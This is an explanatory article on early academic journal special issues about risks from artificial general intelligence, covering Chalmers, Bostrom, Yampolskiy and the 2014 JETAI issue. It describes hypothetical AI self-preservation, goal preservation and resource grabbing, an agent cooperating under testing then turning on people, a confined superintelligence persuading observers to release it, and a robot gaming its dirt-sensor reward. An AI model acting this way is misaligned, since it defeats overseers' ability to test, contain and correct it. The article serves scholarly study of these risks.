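# Early journal special issues on the risks of artificial general intelligence

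## What were these special issues, and which ideas do they assume?

Between 2012 and 2019, five academic journals published special issues (issues on a single theme) that dealt wholly or partly with artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI system that can achieve goals across about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Many contributors argued that such a system could escape human control and endanger humanity. Others disputed this or proposed remedies. The best-known issue is *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), from the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence (JETAI). When these papers appeared, few AI researchers were trying to build a general system. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that within about a decade AGI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for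 many of the largest AI organisations. Readers can now compare the old arguments with working systems, which the original contributors could not do.

### How a special issue works

An ordinary issue of a scholarly journal is a batch of unrelated papers. Researchers send in manuscripts on anything within the journal's scope, the editor asks specialists in the field to review each one, and the accepted papers go into the next free issue. For a special issue, a guest editor who knows the theme invites papers or puts out a call for them, and usually helps to run the reviewing. At Taylor & Francis, which publishes JETAI, guest editors recommend and the journal's own editor decides, according to the publisher's current guidance, *Special issues, supplements, article collections and conference proceedings*. Guest editors who submit a paper of their own must leave its handling to somebody else. (These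 are today's rules, and the practice of 2014 may have differed.)

A conference volume collects papers presented at a meeting, and the organisers run the review, mostly without the publisher's oversight. In practice, special issues and conference volumes overlap. An October 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI produced both. Leading invited papers became the *Minds and Machines* issue *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (2012), and Springer published a separate 415-page book, as the conference site PT-AI records. The JETAI issue also grew out of a conference.

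The journals reviewed papers differently. Papers for the conference behind the JETAI issue went through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and the guest editor then went over them again. Big Data and Cognitive Computing's *Artificial Superintelligence* used single-blind review, in which only the reviewers are anonymous. Informatica, which published *Superintelligence* (2017), required approval from at least two referees outside the author's country. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) describes the Journal of Consciousness Studies issue as a mixture of invited and submitted commentaries on one long article.

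Acceptance in one of these issues probably shows that people already interested in AGI risk found a paper worth printing. It is weaker evidence of what the wider AI field would have thought of it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals, warns in COPE's *Best practices for guest edited collections* (2023) that guest-edited collections expose journals to a greater risk of manipulated review. Nothing suggests manipulation in these five cases, but a milder concern is that the circle of editors and authors was small. The philosopher Vincent Müller edited two of the five issues. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote for two and co-edited two others, one of which contains a paper he co-wrote. In *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017), Matjaž Gams, the editor-in-chief of Informatica, recalls that colleagues at the Future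 of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, led him to Yampolskiy, and that three more guest editors joined within weeks.

| Journal | Year | Guest editors | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Consciousness Studies 19(1–2), and a second issue later that year | 2012 | Uziel Awret | The "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence |
| Minds and Machines 22(2) | 2012 | Vincent Müller | Theory and philosophy of AI |
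| Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence 26(3) | 2014 | Vincent Müller | Risks of general AI |
| Informatica 41(4) | 2017 | Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas, Nell Watson, Roman Yampolskiy | Superintelligence |
| Big Data and Cognitive Computing | 2018–2019 | Roman Yampolskiy, Allison Duettmann | Coordination and strategy for superintelligence |

Two of the entries fit the description only loosely. The Minds and Machines issue covered the philosophy of AI in general and is included for one of its five papers, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the goals of very intelligent machines. The publisher of the Big Data and Cognitive Computing collection posted each paper on acceptance, listed the papers together on a web page and later reprinted them as a book, so they never appeared as a single issue of the journal. The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) published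 individual papers on the subject rather than a special issue.

### Specialised AI, and the people who wanted something else

A chess program that can beat every human player but can't read a letter or plan a train journey is a specialised, or narrow, AI. An AGI would do all three about as well as a person, and would pick up new tasks that nobody had prepared it for. Being superhuman at one thing does not make a system general, so Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

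Superintelligence lies further along the same scale. *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (Carey, Maas and colleagues, 2017), from the Informatica issue, adopts Bostrom's definition, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term has since come to require greater capability. Genewein and colleagues reserve it for systems that outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts, so a machine that counted as superintelligent in the older papers might not qualify today.

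The founders of AI in the 1950s aimed for general intelligence. By the early 2010s, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014), the editorial to the JETAI issue, nearly all actual work was on specialised technology, and many of the people doing it no longer used the term AI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter 2012) offers reasons for the retreat. Intelligence was an old, difficult and politically charged subject, people could build useful narrow systems without a theory of it, and many believed it could not be defined mathematically. Hutter had spent ten years on such a definition, so he had a stake in calling the neglect a mistake, but others agree that the subject was neglected. In 2017 Gams, who admired the new neural networks for beating people at recognising images, still wrote that AI "stubbornly lacks general intelligence".

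The term AGI spread from a small group that wanted to return to the original aim. The fifth meeting of their conference series, at Oxford in December 2012, drew about 150 people. For scale, IJCAI, a large general AI conference, received 2,294 papers in 2016. According to Müller's editorial, members of this community held that existing approaches could in principle reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. This was a minority opinion even among those who found mainstream AI too limited. *Introduction* (Müller, 2012), which opens the Minds and Machines issue, lists AGI as one of several directions, alongside work on robots with bodies and on models drawn from neuroscience.

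The papers in the special issues analyse idealised agents borrowed from economics and mathematics, because no general system existed to examine and researchers did not agree on how one would work.

### Utility, expected utility and reward

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome (or to every possible history of the world), with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Since it rarely knows what an action will lead to, for each action it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

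Suppose a traveller must decide whether to board a plane that has a 3% chance of crashing. Let a safe arrival be worth 100, staying at home 0, and death in a crash −10,000. Then

- boarding: 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × (−10,000) = 97 − 300 = −203
- staying at home: 0

and the traveller stays at home. With a crash risk of one in a million, boarding comes out at about 99.99 and the traveller flies. The two options balance at a risk of just under 1%.

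The 3% plane is Müller's own example, though the utilities above are only illustrative. He uses it to argue that even a 3% chance of human extinction from AI would be ample reason to research the risk. This works as a reply to people who dismiss the subject because disaster is unlikely, but it does not establish the 3% figure. It also overlooks that getting off the plane removes the traveller's danger completely, whereas research reduces the danger by an unknown and perhaps very small amount. The expected utility of the research depends on that amount.

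A utility function also determines what an agent ignores. If the traveller's utility function measured only punctuality, a plane that dumped fuel over a town to arrive on time would score as well as any other punctual plane, even if the traveller bore the town no malice. Much of the worry in the special issues is that far more capable agents could ignore harms that their utility functions leave out.

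A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward, a number that arrives from outside after each action, instead of starting with a utility function over outcomes. It learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Hutter gives the example of chess with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, where the agent has to work out from the result which moves were good. A cleaning robot with a utility function over the state of the room scores well only if the room is clean, whereas a robot that maximises reward from a dirt sensor scores well whenever the sensor detects no dirt, even if the room is still dirty.

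These ideas all assume that an advanced AI will be an agent with goals. Müller was uneasy about this assumption and pointed out that a superintelligence might have no goals or might not be an individual.

### AIXI

AIXI is the most extreme of these idealised agents. Hutter, who devised it, presents it as a mathematical definition of the most intelligent possible reinforcement learner that starts out knowing nothing about its world. In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it perceives and discards those that conflict with anything it has seen so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This favours short programs, which stand for simple explanations, and so makes precise the old advice to prefer such explanations. AIXI then calculates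 the total future reward that each course of action would bring under each remaining program, averages the results using the weights, and acts on the plan with the highest average.

For example, an agent faces two levers and has pulled only the left one, receiving a reward of 1 every time. Assume that only two programs fit this record. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever always gives the reward and the right lever never does. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever has given the reward until now, but from now on only the right lever will. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward of the next pull is therefore 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, and the agent pulls left. If it gets no reward, that rules out the first program, and the agent switches to the right lever.

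The real AIXI does this with all programs at once and looks ahead over its entire lifetime. No computer can do that, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish running, so researchers can only approximate AIXI. Hutter reports that one approximation learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pacman without being given the rules. AIXI is "most intelligent" only in the sense that no other agent collects more reward on average over all computable worlds, with simple worlds counting for more. In any particular world, a specialist may beat it.

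AIXI appealed to writers on risk because it is completely specified. Hutter lists questions about such an agent, including whether it would manipulate its teacher or try to preserve itself, and argues that mathematics could eventually answer them. But AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in. This flaw becomes important once the papers turn to agents that alter themselves. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, but they acknowledge the flaw and point to recent work on repairing it. They also concede that modern AI owes little to the theory.

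### Good's intelligence explosion

The oldest of the shared ideas, the "intelligence explosion", comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012) describes the same idea as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

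The first step of the argument is hard to reject. If people managed to build the machine, and it is much better than people at building machines, then it should be able to build something better than itself. The argument leaves open how fast this would happen. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and each generation designs twice as fast as the one before. The waiting times are then two years, one year, six months and so on, and any number of generations fits within four years. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel, every generation takes two years, and progress is steady, without an explosion. If the difficulty triples each time, progress slows down. The outcome therefore depends on whether skill rises faster than difficulty, which Good's premises do not settle. Genewein and colleagues treat the question as open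 even now that AI has begun to automate parts of AI research. They expect frictions to slow progress eventually, but say that nobody knows at what point.

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too early. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* records his forecast that one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was more careful about the danger than his admirers sometimes remember. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, but in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) he had already named the extermination of the human race as a possible result, and had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His famous 1965 line that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" comes with the condition that the machine is "docile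 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Awret quotes the line without the condition when introducing the 2012 commentaries, while Müller quotes both two years later.

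## How did the risks of AGI first reach academic journals, from 2010 to 2013?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. By "singularity" he meant Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers complained that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the subject. The debate had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. He listed exceptions, including two symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised in 1999 and 2000. The idea also met with hostility. The day after Chalmers gave a talk on the singularity in New York in November 2009, the blog Rationally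 Speaking (2009) attributed his views to reading too much science fiction.

### Chalmers' argument

Chalmers set the argument out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it failed. In his shorthand, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

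1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead. Defeaters do not include everything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion trivial. If intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, for instance, that would refute a premise.

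Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside some philosophers' objection that an emulation would lack real understanding or consciousness. He reasoned that a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

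The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Biological reproduction does not qualify because, as he remarked, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation does not qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers replied that emulated brains running on fast hardware would help people find an extendible method, which is plausible but a further assumption.

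The third premise rests on Good's reasoning, which assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off at about 21% above its starting point.

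In support of the thesis, Chalmers pointed out that a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, since Turing relied heavily on other people's mathematics and engineering. The argument also requires a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" means something. Chalmers conceded that for any scale on which the argument works there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, and he required only that the scale match ordinary intuitions. He also offered a version that doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase along with it. He left open which abilities would increase, but thought scientific skill a better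 candidate than happiness.

Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of will or a deliberate ban. Cadets and staff at West Point told him that the United States would not impose a ban, because a foreign power might then build advanced AI first. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

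### How he proposed to constrain such systems

Chalmers distinguished internal constraints, which shape what a system values, from external constraints on its contact with people. He thought the safest approach to values was to emulate or enhance human brains. The resulting systems would probably share basic human values, including faults that people at least understand. Designers would have to give any other system its values, either directly, by writing a utility function, or indirectly, by training or evolving the system and rewarding or selecting certain behaviour. If a very powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, he wrote, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

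The external constraint Chalmers discussed was the "leakproof singularity". Developers would create the first systems inside a simulated world with no way out and study them there before deciding whether to release them. Chalmers then argued that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because anybody who observes the simulation receives information from it. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could use that channel to persuade observers to release it. He therefore argued that information must not leak in either, and warned specifically against giving such a system human texts. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems. One of the seven maxims summarizing his advice is "Minimize input". Developers of large language models have instead trained them on enormous quantities of human writing.

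### The Journal of Consciousness Studies replies

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret recalls that the two of them agreed at one of the closing parties that the subject would suit a special issue. Enough commentaries came in to fill two issues. When the plan became known on LessWrong, a web forum whose members took a strong interest in AI risk, one reader predicted that most of the replies would be negative or would play the idea down. Another expected the issue to give junior academics social permission to publish on such questions.

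The pessimistic forecast was wrong, at least by Chalmers' own count in his 2012 reply. Of the 26 contributions, four endorsed a singularity outright, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. His count leaves out one paper, on consciousness. Awret had invited many of the authors, however, so the balance is weak evidence of academic opinion at large. Only three papers dealt mainly with how to handle a singularity.

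The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the third premise. He argued that a series of improvements approaches a limit if each is much smaller than the last, and that no method yields improvements forever. Chalmers answered that his definitions fix a minimum size for each step, and that he needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether every generation could take a step of that size. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, also claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers' sense unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. This would weaken Chalmers' argument less than it seems to, since a machine could far outperform people without solving every such problem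 quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse. Hanson also proposed treating conflict with machines like conflict between generations, with contracts under which the old pay the young to stay loyal. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer, or that far more powerful systems would respect human law, and he pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Chalmers has the stronger argument about contracts, unless the machines already have values that incline them to keep agreements.

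The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated if advanced civilisations run many simulations of beings like us. Prinz suggested that our creators would destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would run unobserved, like a job a scientist leaves running overnight, so nobody would step in. He added that destruction would in any case be a "defeater", one of the exceptions his conclusion already allowed for. Chalmers's argument therefore establishes little, since he could accept that humanity is doomed and still keep his conclusion.

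Daniel Dennett spent most of his paper on Chalmers' theory of consciousness. In its opening, which the blog Man Without Qualities reprinted in *Chalmers' Singularity*, he treats the 2010 article as a mystery story that reveals its solution only at the end. His one concrete objection to the article's argument was that any human measure of intelligence will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about. Dennett also called the subject "a singularly imprudent pastime", because it drew attention away from humanity's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands free to worry about the internet.

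Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were sympathetic to Chalmers, but their paper influenced him more than the sceptics' papers did. They pointed out that human-level intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Even then, we would find ourselves on one of the lucky planets, because only there would anyone exist to ask the question. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence that engineers can reproduce it. They also offered some evidence on the other side, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. In response, Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from brain emulation. He did not mention that this stronger case for his first premise gives less support to his second, because he had classed emulation as a route to AI that is not extendible.

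Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole case might depend on it. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander at least touched on it, arguing that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. The sharpest test of the thesis came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who imagined a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. One reply is that a pupil's brain has a fixed capacity whereas engineers can enlarge a machine, but that claim about machines needs its own evidence.

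Some of the first issue dismayed LessWrong readers when it came out. In the comments on a post by lukeprog (2012), *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, several singled out the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. One reader wondered whether the Singularity Institute would gain any standing by appearing alongside such contributors, and another remarked that symposium issues often get lighter review than ordinary ones.

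### Bostrom's two theses

Müller's first special issue, Minds and Machines 22(2), appeared in the same year and included Bostrom's paper, which mattered more for later work than any other in the issue. The issue grew out of a conference in Thessaloniki where, according to PT-AI, Bostrom was an invited speaker and Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, gave a keynote. Their papers appear one after the other in the issue. Dreyfus warned against the "first step fallacy", mistaking an early success for the first step towards human-level intelligence. In his introduction, Müller called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable" and noted that it was central to both papers. Bostrom asked what such machines would want if they were built and did not argue that they were coming, so Dreyfus could be right about the prospects of AI without refuting him.

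Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal as something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. AIXI, a theoretical agent, illustrates the thesis because it pursues whatever reward its designers choose.

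The main objection comes from the tradition of Immanuel Kant. If some goals are more rational than others, a sufficiently intelligent agent might see this and change its goals. Chalmers had raised this possibility in 2010, noting that an intelligence explosion might then bring a "morality explosion" with it, although he sympathized more with David Hume, who held that reason does not dictate what to want.

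Bostrom replied that his argument does not depend on Hume being right. An agent might have other desires that override its moral beliefs, or might never form those beliefs. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well. So could a machine that lacks whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truth. The reply succeeds, partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes that faculty. It shows that a superintelligence with bizarre goals is possible, but not how likely people are to build one. Bostrom thought that a digit-counter would probably be easier to build than a machine with human values. However, he was imagining a designer who specifies the goal, and it is less clear that this is true of systems that learn from human writing.

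His instrumental convergence thesis explains why harmless-sounding goals might still be dangerous. Some subgoals help with nearly every final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. (Omohundro had earlier called these subgoals "drives", a word Bostrom avoided because it suggests a psychological urge.) Bostrom discusses five and gives exceptions to each:

| Subgoal | Why it helps | When it may not |
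|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Keeping its present final goals | A future self with other goals would stop pursuing these | Partners will trade only with an agent that binds itself to new goals |
| Greater intelligence and knowledge | Better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
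| Better technology | More output from the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it returns |
| More resources | Matter and energy serve almost any purpose | Expansion is expensive, or rivals already hold the resources |

An agent with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. It can never be quite certain that it counted them correctly, so it acquires more resources to keep checking. As an illustration, if the machine starts 99% sure and each check halves the remaining doubt, the first check adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. If checking has no downside, the machine always has a reason to check again, but if each check has a downside equivalent to losing 0.1 points, it stops after three.

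That example also raises the most serious objection to the thesis, which is that a subgoal can be useful without being worth pursuing without limit. How far an agent pursues it depends on what the agent must give up and on its rivals. Bostrom acknowledges this. His most dramatic forecast, of an agent that spreads through the universe in self-copying probes, applies to a superintelligence that has advanced technology and no serious opponents. He admits that the strategic complications are poorly understood for agents among equals. The thesis is therefore most reliable for the case that worried him most, and supports far fewer conclusions about a world of many comparable systems. He also warns against relying on tests in that worst case, because an agent that wants only digits of pi may cooperate with people while cooperation gets it more digits, and turn on them when it no longer does.

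### The Singularity Institute turns to peer review

The Singularity Institute, whose workshops Chalmers had contrasted with academic debate, was by now also trying to publish in journals. A 2012 blog post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, lists five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's research fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011, and eight more expected in 2012. Publishers' delays pushed four of the eight into 2013, but a later update to the post still lists eight for 2012 because four conference papers had replaced them. Three of the delayed publications were chapters for a Springer book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose editors printed critical comments after some of the chapters. The book's table of contents lists, for example, a reply by Hanson to a chapter by the institute's Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

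One paper that did come out on time was *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. They argue that machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines, had gone wrong. Most of the field's papers were about which human moral theory to program in, and dealt with machines no cleverer than people. In their view, rules of behaviour would fail against a superintelligence because it could find a way round them. Testing whether a machine can predict people's moral judgements would not help either, since it may predict them perfectly and still not have the goal of acting on them.

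Yampolskiy and Fox instead wanted an engineering discipline whose grand challenge would be to build a safety mechanism that still works after a machine has redesigned itself thousands of times. Ideally, each version would prove that its successor is safe. They acknowledged that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. Roughly, the theorem says that a consistent system of proof can establish "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A machine therefore cannot show in general that a successor using the same system will prove only true things about safety. Yampolskiy and Fox took some comfort in the idea that the machine would try to preserve its goals. But a machine with the wrong goals would try to preserve them too, which makes it all the more important to get the goals right at the start.

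As a stopgap, they suggest confining the machine and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and ask the machine which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and because a person devised both cures, neither can be a trick by the machine. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years. This looks fairly safe, but limiting the machine to such questions would rule out most of the uses that would make a superintelligence worth building.

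Yampolskiy and Fox also called AGI research without careful safety design unethical. They proposed review boards like those that oversee medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. They cited as a precedent the rules for recombinant DNA experiments that biologists drew up at Asilomar in the 1970s and that scientists largely obeyed. One reader of *Three new papers on AI risk* objected that boards would slow down whoever submitted to them and let others get there first, much as the officers at West Point had told Chalmers. The medical and social science boards that Yampolskiy and Fox describe are also a weaker precedent than they appear, because they oversee universities, while companies now do much of the work on AGI. Finally, Yampolskiy and Fox asked for peer-reviewed journals and conferences devoted to the ethics and safety of future AGI.

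## How was the 2014 issue put together, and who wrote in it?

Yampolskiy and Fox had asked for conferences on the safety of future AGI, and the University of Oxford hosted one on 10 and 11 December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, organised the conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts) at St Anne's College. According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller's editorial for the JETAI issue, he and Bostrom handled the academic side with help from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the practical organisation.

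AGI-Impacts shared its venue and most of its audience with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI. Those researchers had proposed the joint meeting, and Müller thanked them for their openness about safety. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists two afternoon sessions for AGI-Impacts, with free admission for anyone registered for AGI-12. This probably helps explain why the vast majority of AGI-12's 150 or so participants also attended AGI-Impacts.

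The two keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Schneier argued that security depends on trust and that many parties, including states, undermine it. Omohundro spoke about the dangers of machines that make their own decisions, and his talk became the first paper in the issue.

### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The organisers asked for abstracts of 400 to 800 words in their call for papers (Oxford Martin School, *Artificial General Intelligence*) and said that JETAI would publish a selection of the papers in 2013. They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. Since authors had to send only abstracts, the reviewers seem to have judged those rather than finished papers. Of the 11 accepted papers and two keynotes, nine arrived in time for the issue and passed a further review by Müller.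 He also checked them with plagiarism software, which he found useful for catching sloppy referencing and authors who recycled their own work. He mentions no other review of the full papers.

Eight of the nine papers came from the 39 submissions, about one in five of them. The ninth, Omohundro's, began as an invited keynote. People who had helped organise the conference wrote or co-wrote two of the eight.

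The issue leaves out some of the work presented in Oxford that week. The Singularity Institute had offered $1,000 for the best paper, at either conference, on how to design a safe AGI. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Bill Hibbard won with *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, but he had presented it at AGI-12, which published its own proceedings. The issue also lacks Schneier's keynote and a talk by Carl Shulman on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones.

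The issue was originally going to be called "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", the title Omohundro (2013) gave when he posted a preprint of his paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, that February. Müller dropped "impacts" because the submissions dealt mostly with risks. The organisers had wanted a broader discussion, and their announcement, Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact*, also mentions benefits. The issue's focus on risks therefore partly reflects who chose to submit.

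JETAI received Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, on 28 March 2013 and accepted it on 25 April, but did not put it online until 25 April 2014. The other eight papers came out between 8 April and 15 May, according to the journal's contents page, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, so the journal probably held finished papers until the whole issue was ready. The editorial followed on 24 June. Armstrong announced his paper in a LessWrong post of the same title, writing that the journal had "finally!" published it. When readers complained about the paywall, he posted a link to a free copy.

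### The contributors

| Authors | Affiliation at the time | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | Even a chess-playing AI could become dangerous by acquiring resources, so designers need proofs of safety |
| Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | FHI (Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh); Singularity Institute (Sotala) | Famous predictions about AI have been poor, and experts are overconfident |
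| Ted Goertzel | Rutgers University | Over the next 10 to 25 years, progress will depend increasingly on general rather than narrow AI |
| Miles Brundage | Arizona State University | Machine ethics has serious limits, which stem from the nature of ethics itself |
| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | Designers must stop agents from satisfying their utility functions by worthless shortcuts |
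| Ben Goertzel | Novamente | An AGI of a certain design may be able to keep its benevolent goals as it improves itself |
| Alexey Potapov, Sergey Rodionov | AIDEUS, Russia | An agent like AIXI should learn its values from more mature systems |
| András Kornai | SZTAKI, Hungary | A sufficiently rational and autonomous agent will come to understand what is moral |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI | Emulated brains might suffer, so people must consider how to treat them |

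Three of the 12 authors worked at the institute that ran the conference, and Ted Goertzel, a sociologist, is Ben Goertzel's father. The circle was small, but its members disagreed. Ben Goertzel, who opened AGI-12, was trying to build the kind of system that Omohundro warned about. Kornai hoped that rationality would lead a machine to morality, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine could in principle have almost any goal.

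Omohundro later became chief scientist of AIBrain, which develops AI for conversation, robotics and other uses, according to *The ethical implications of artificial intelligence*, a How Researchers Changed the World podcast episode about his JETAI paper. Brundage went on to work on policy at OpenAI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

### Müller's doubts

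Müller ended his editorial with reservations about the whole subject, beginning with the vocabulary. He considered the word "singularity" more or less discredited among academics, except in Chalmers' article and the debate that followed it. None of the authors used it for the future of AI, and only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title or subtitle. He associated the word with techno-optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who he thought ignored the risks of AI and confused intelligence with computing power. He added that the Singularity Institute had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The name change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute had agreed to it as part of selling its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate organisation, Singularity University, to avoid confusion between the two brands.

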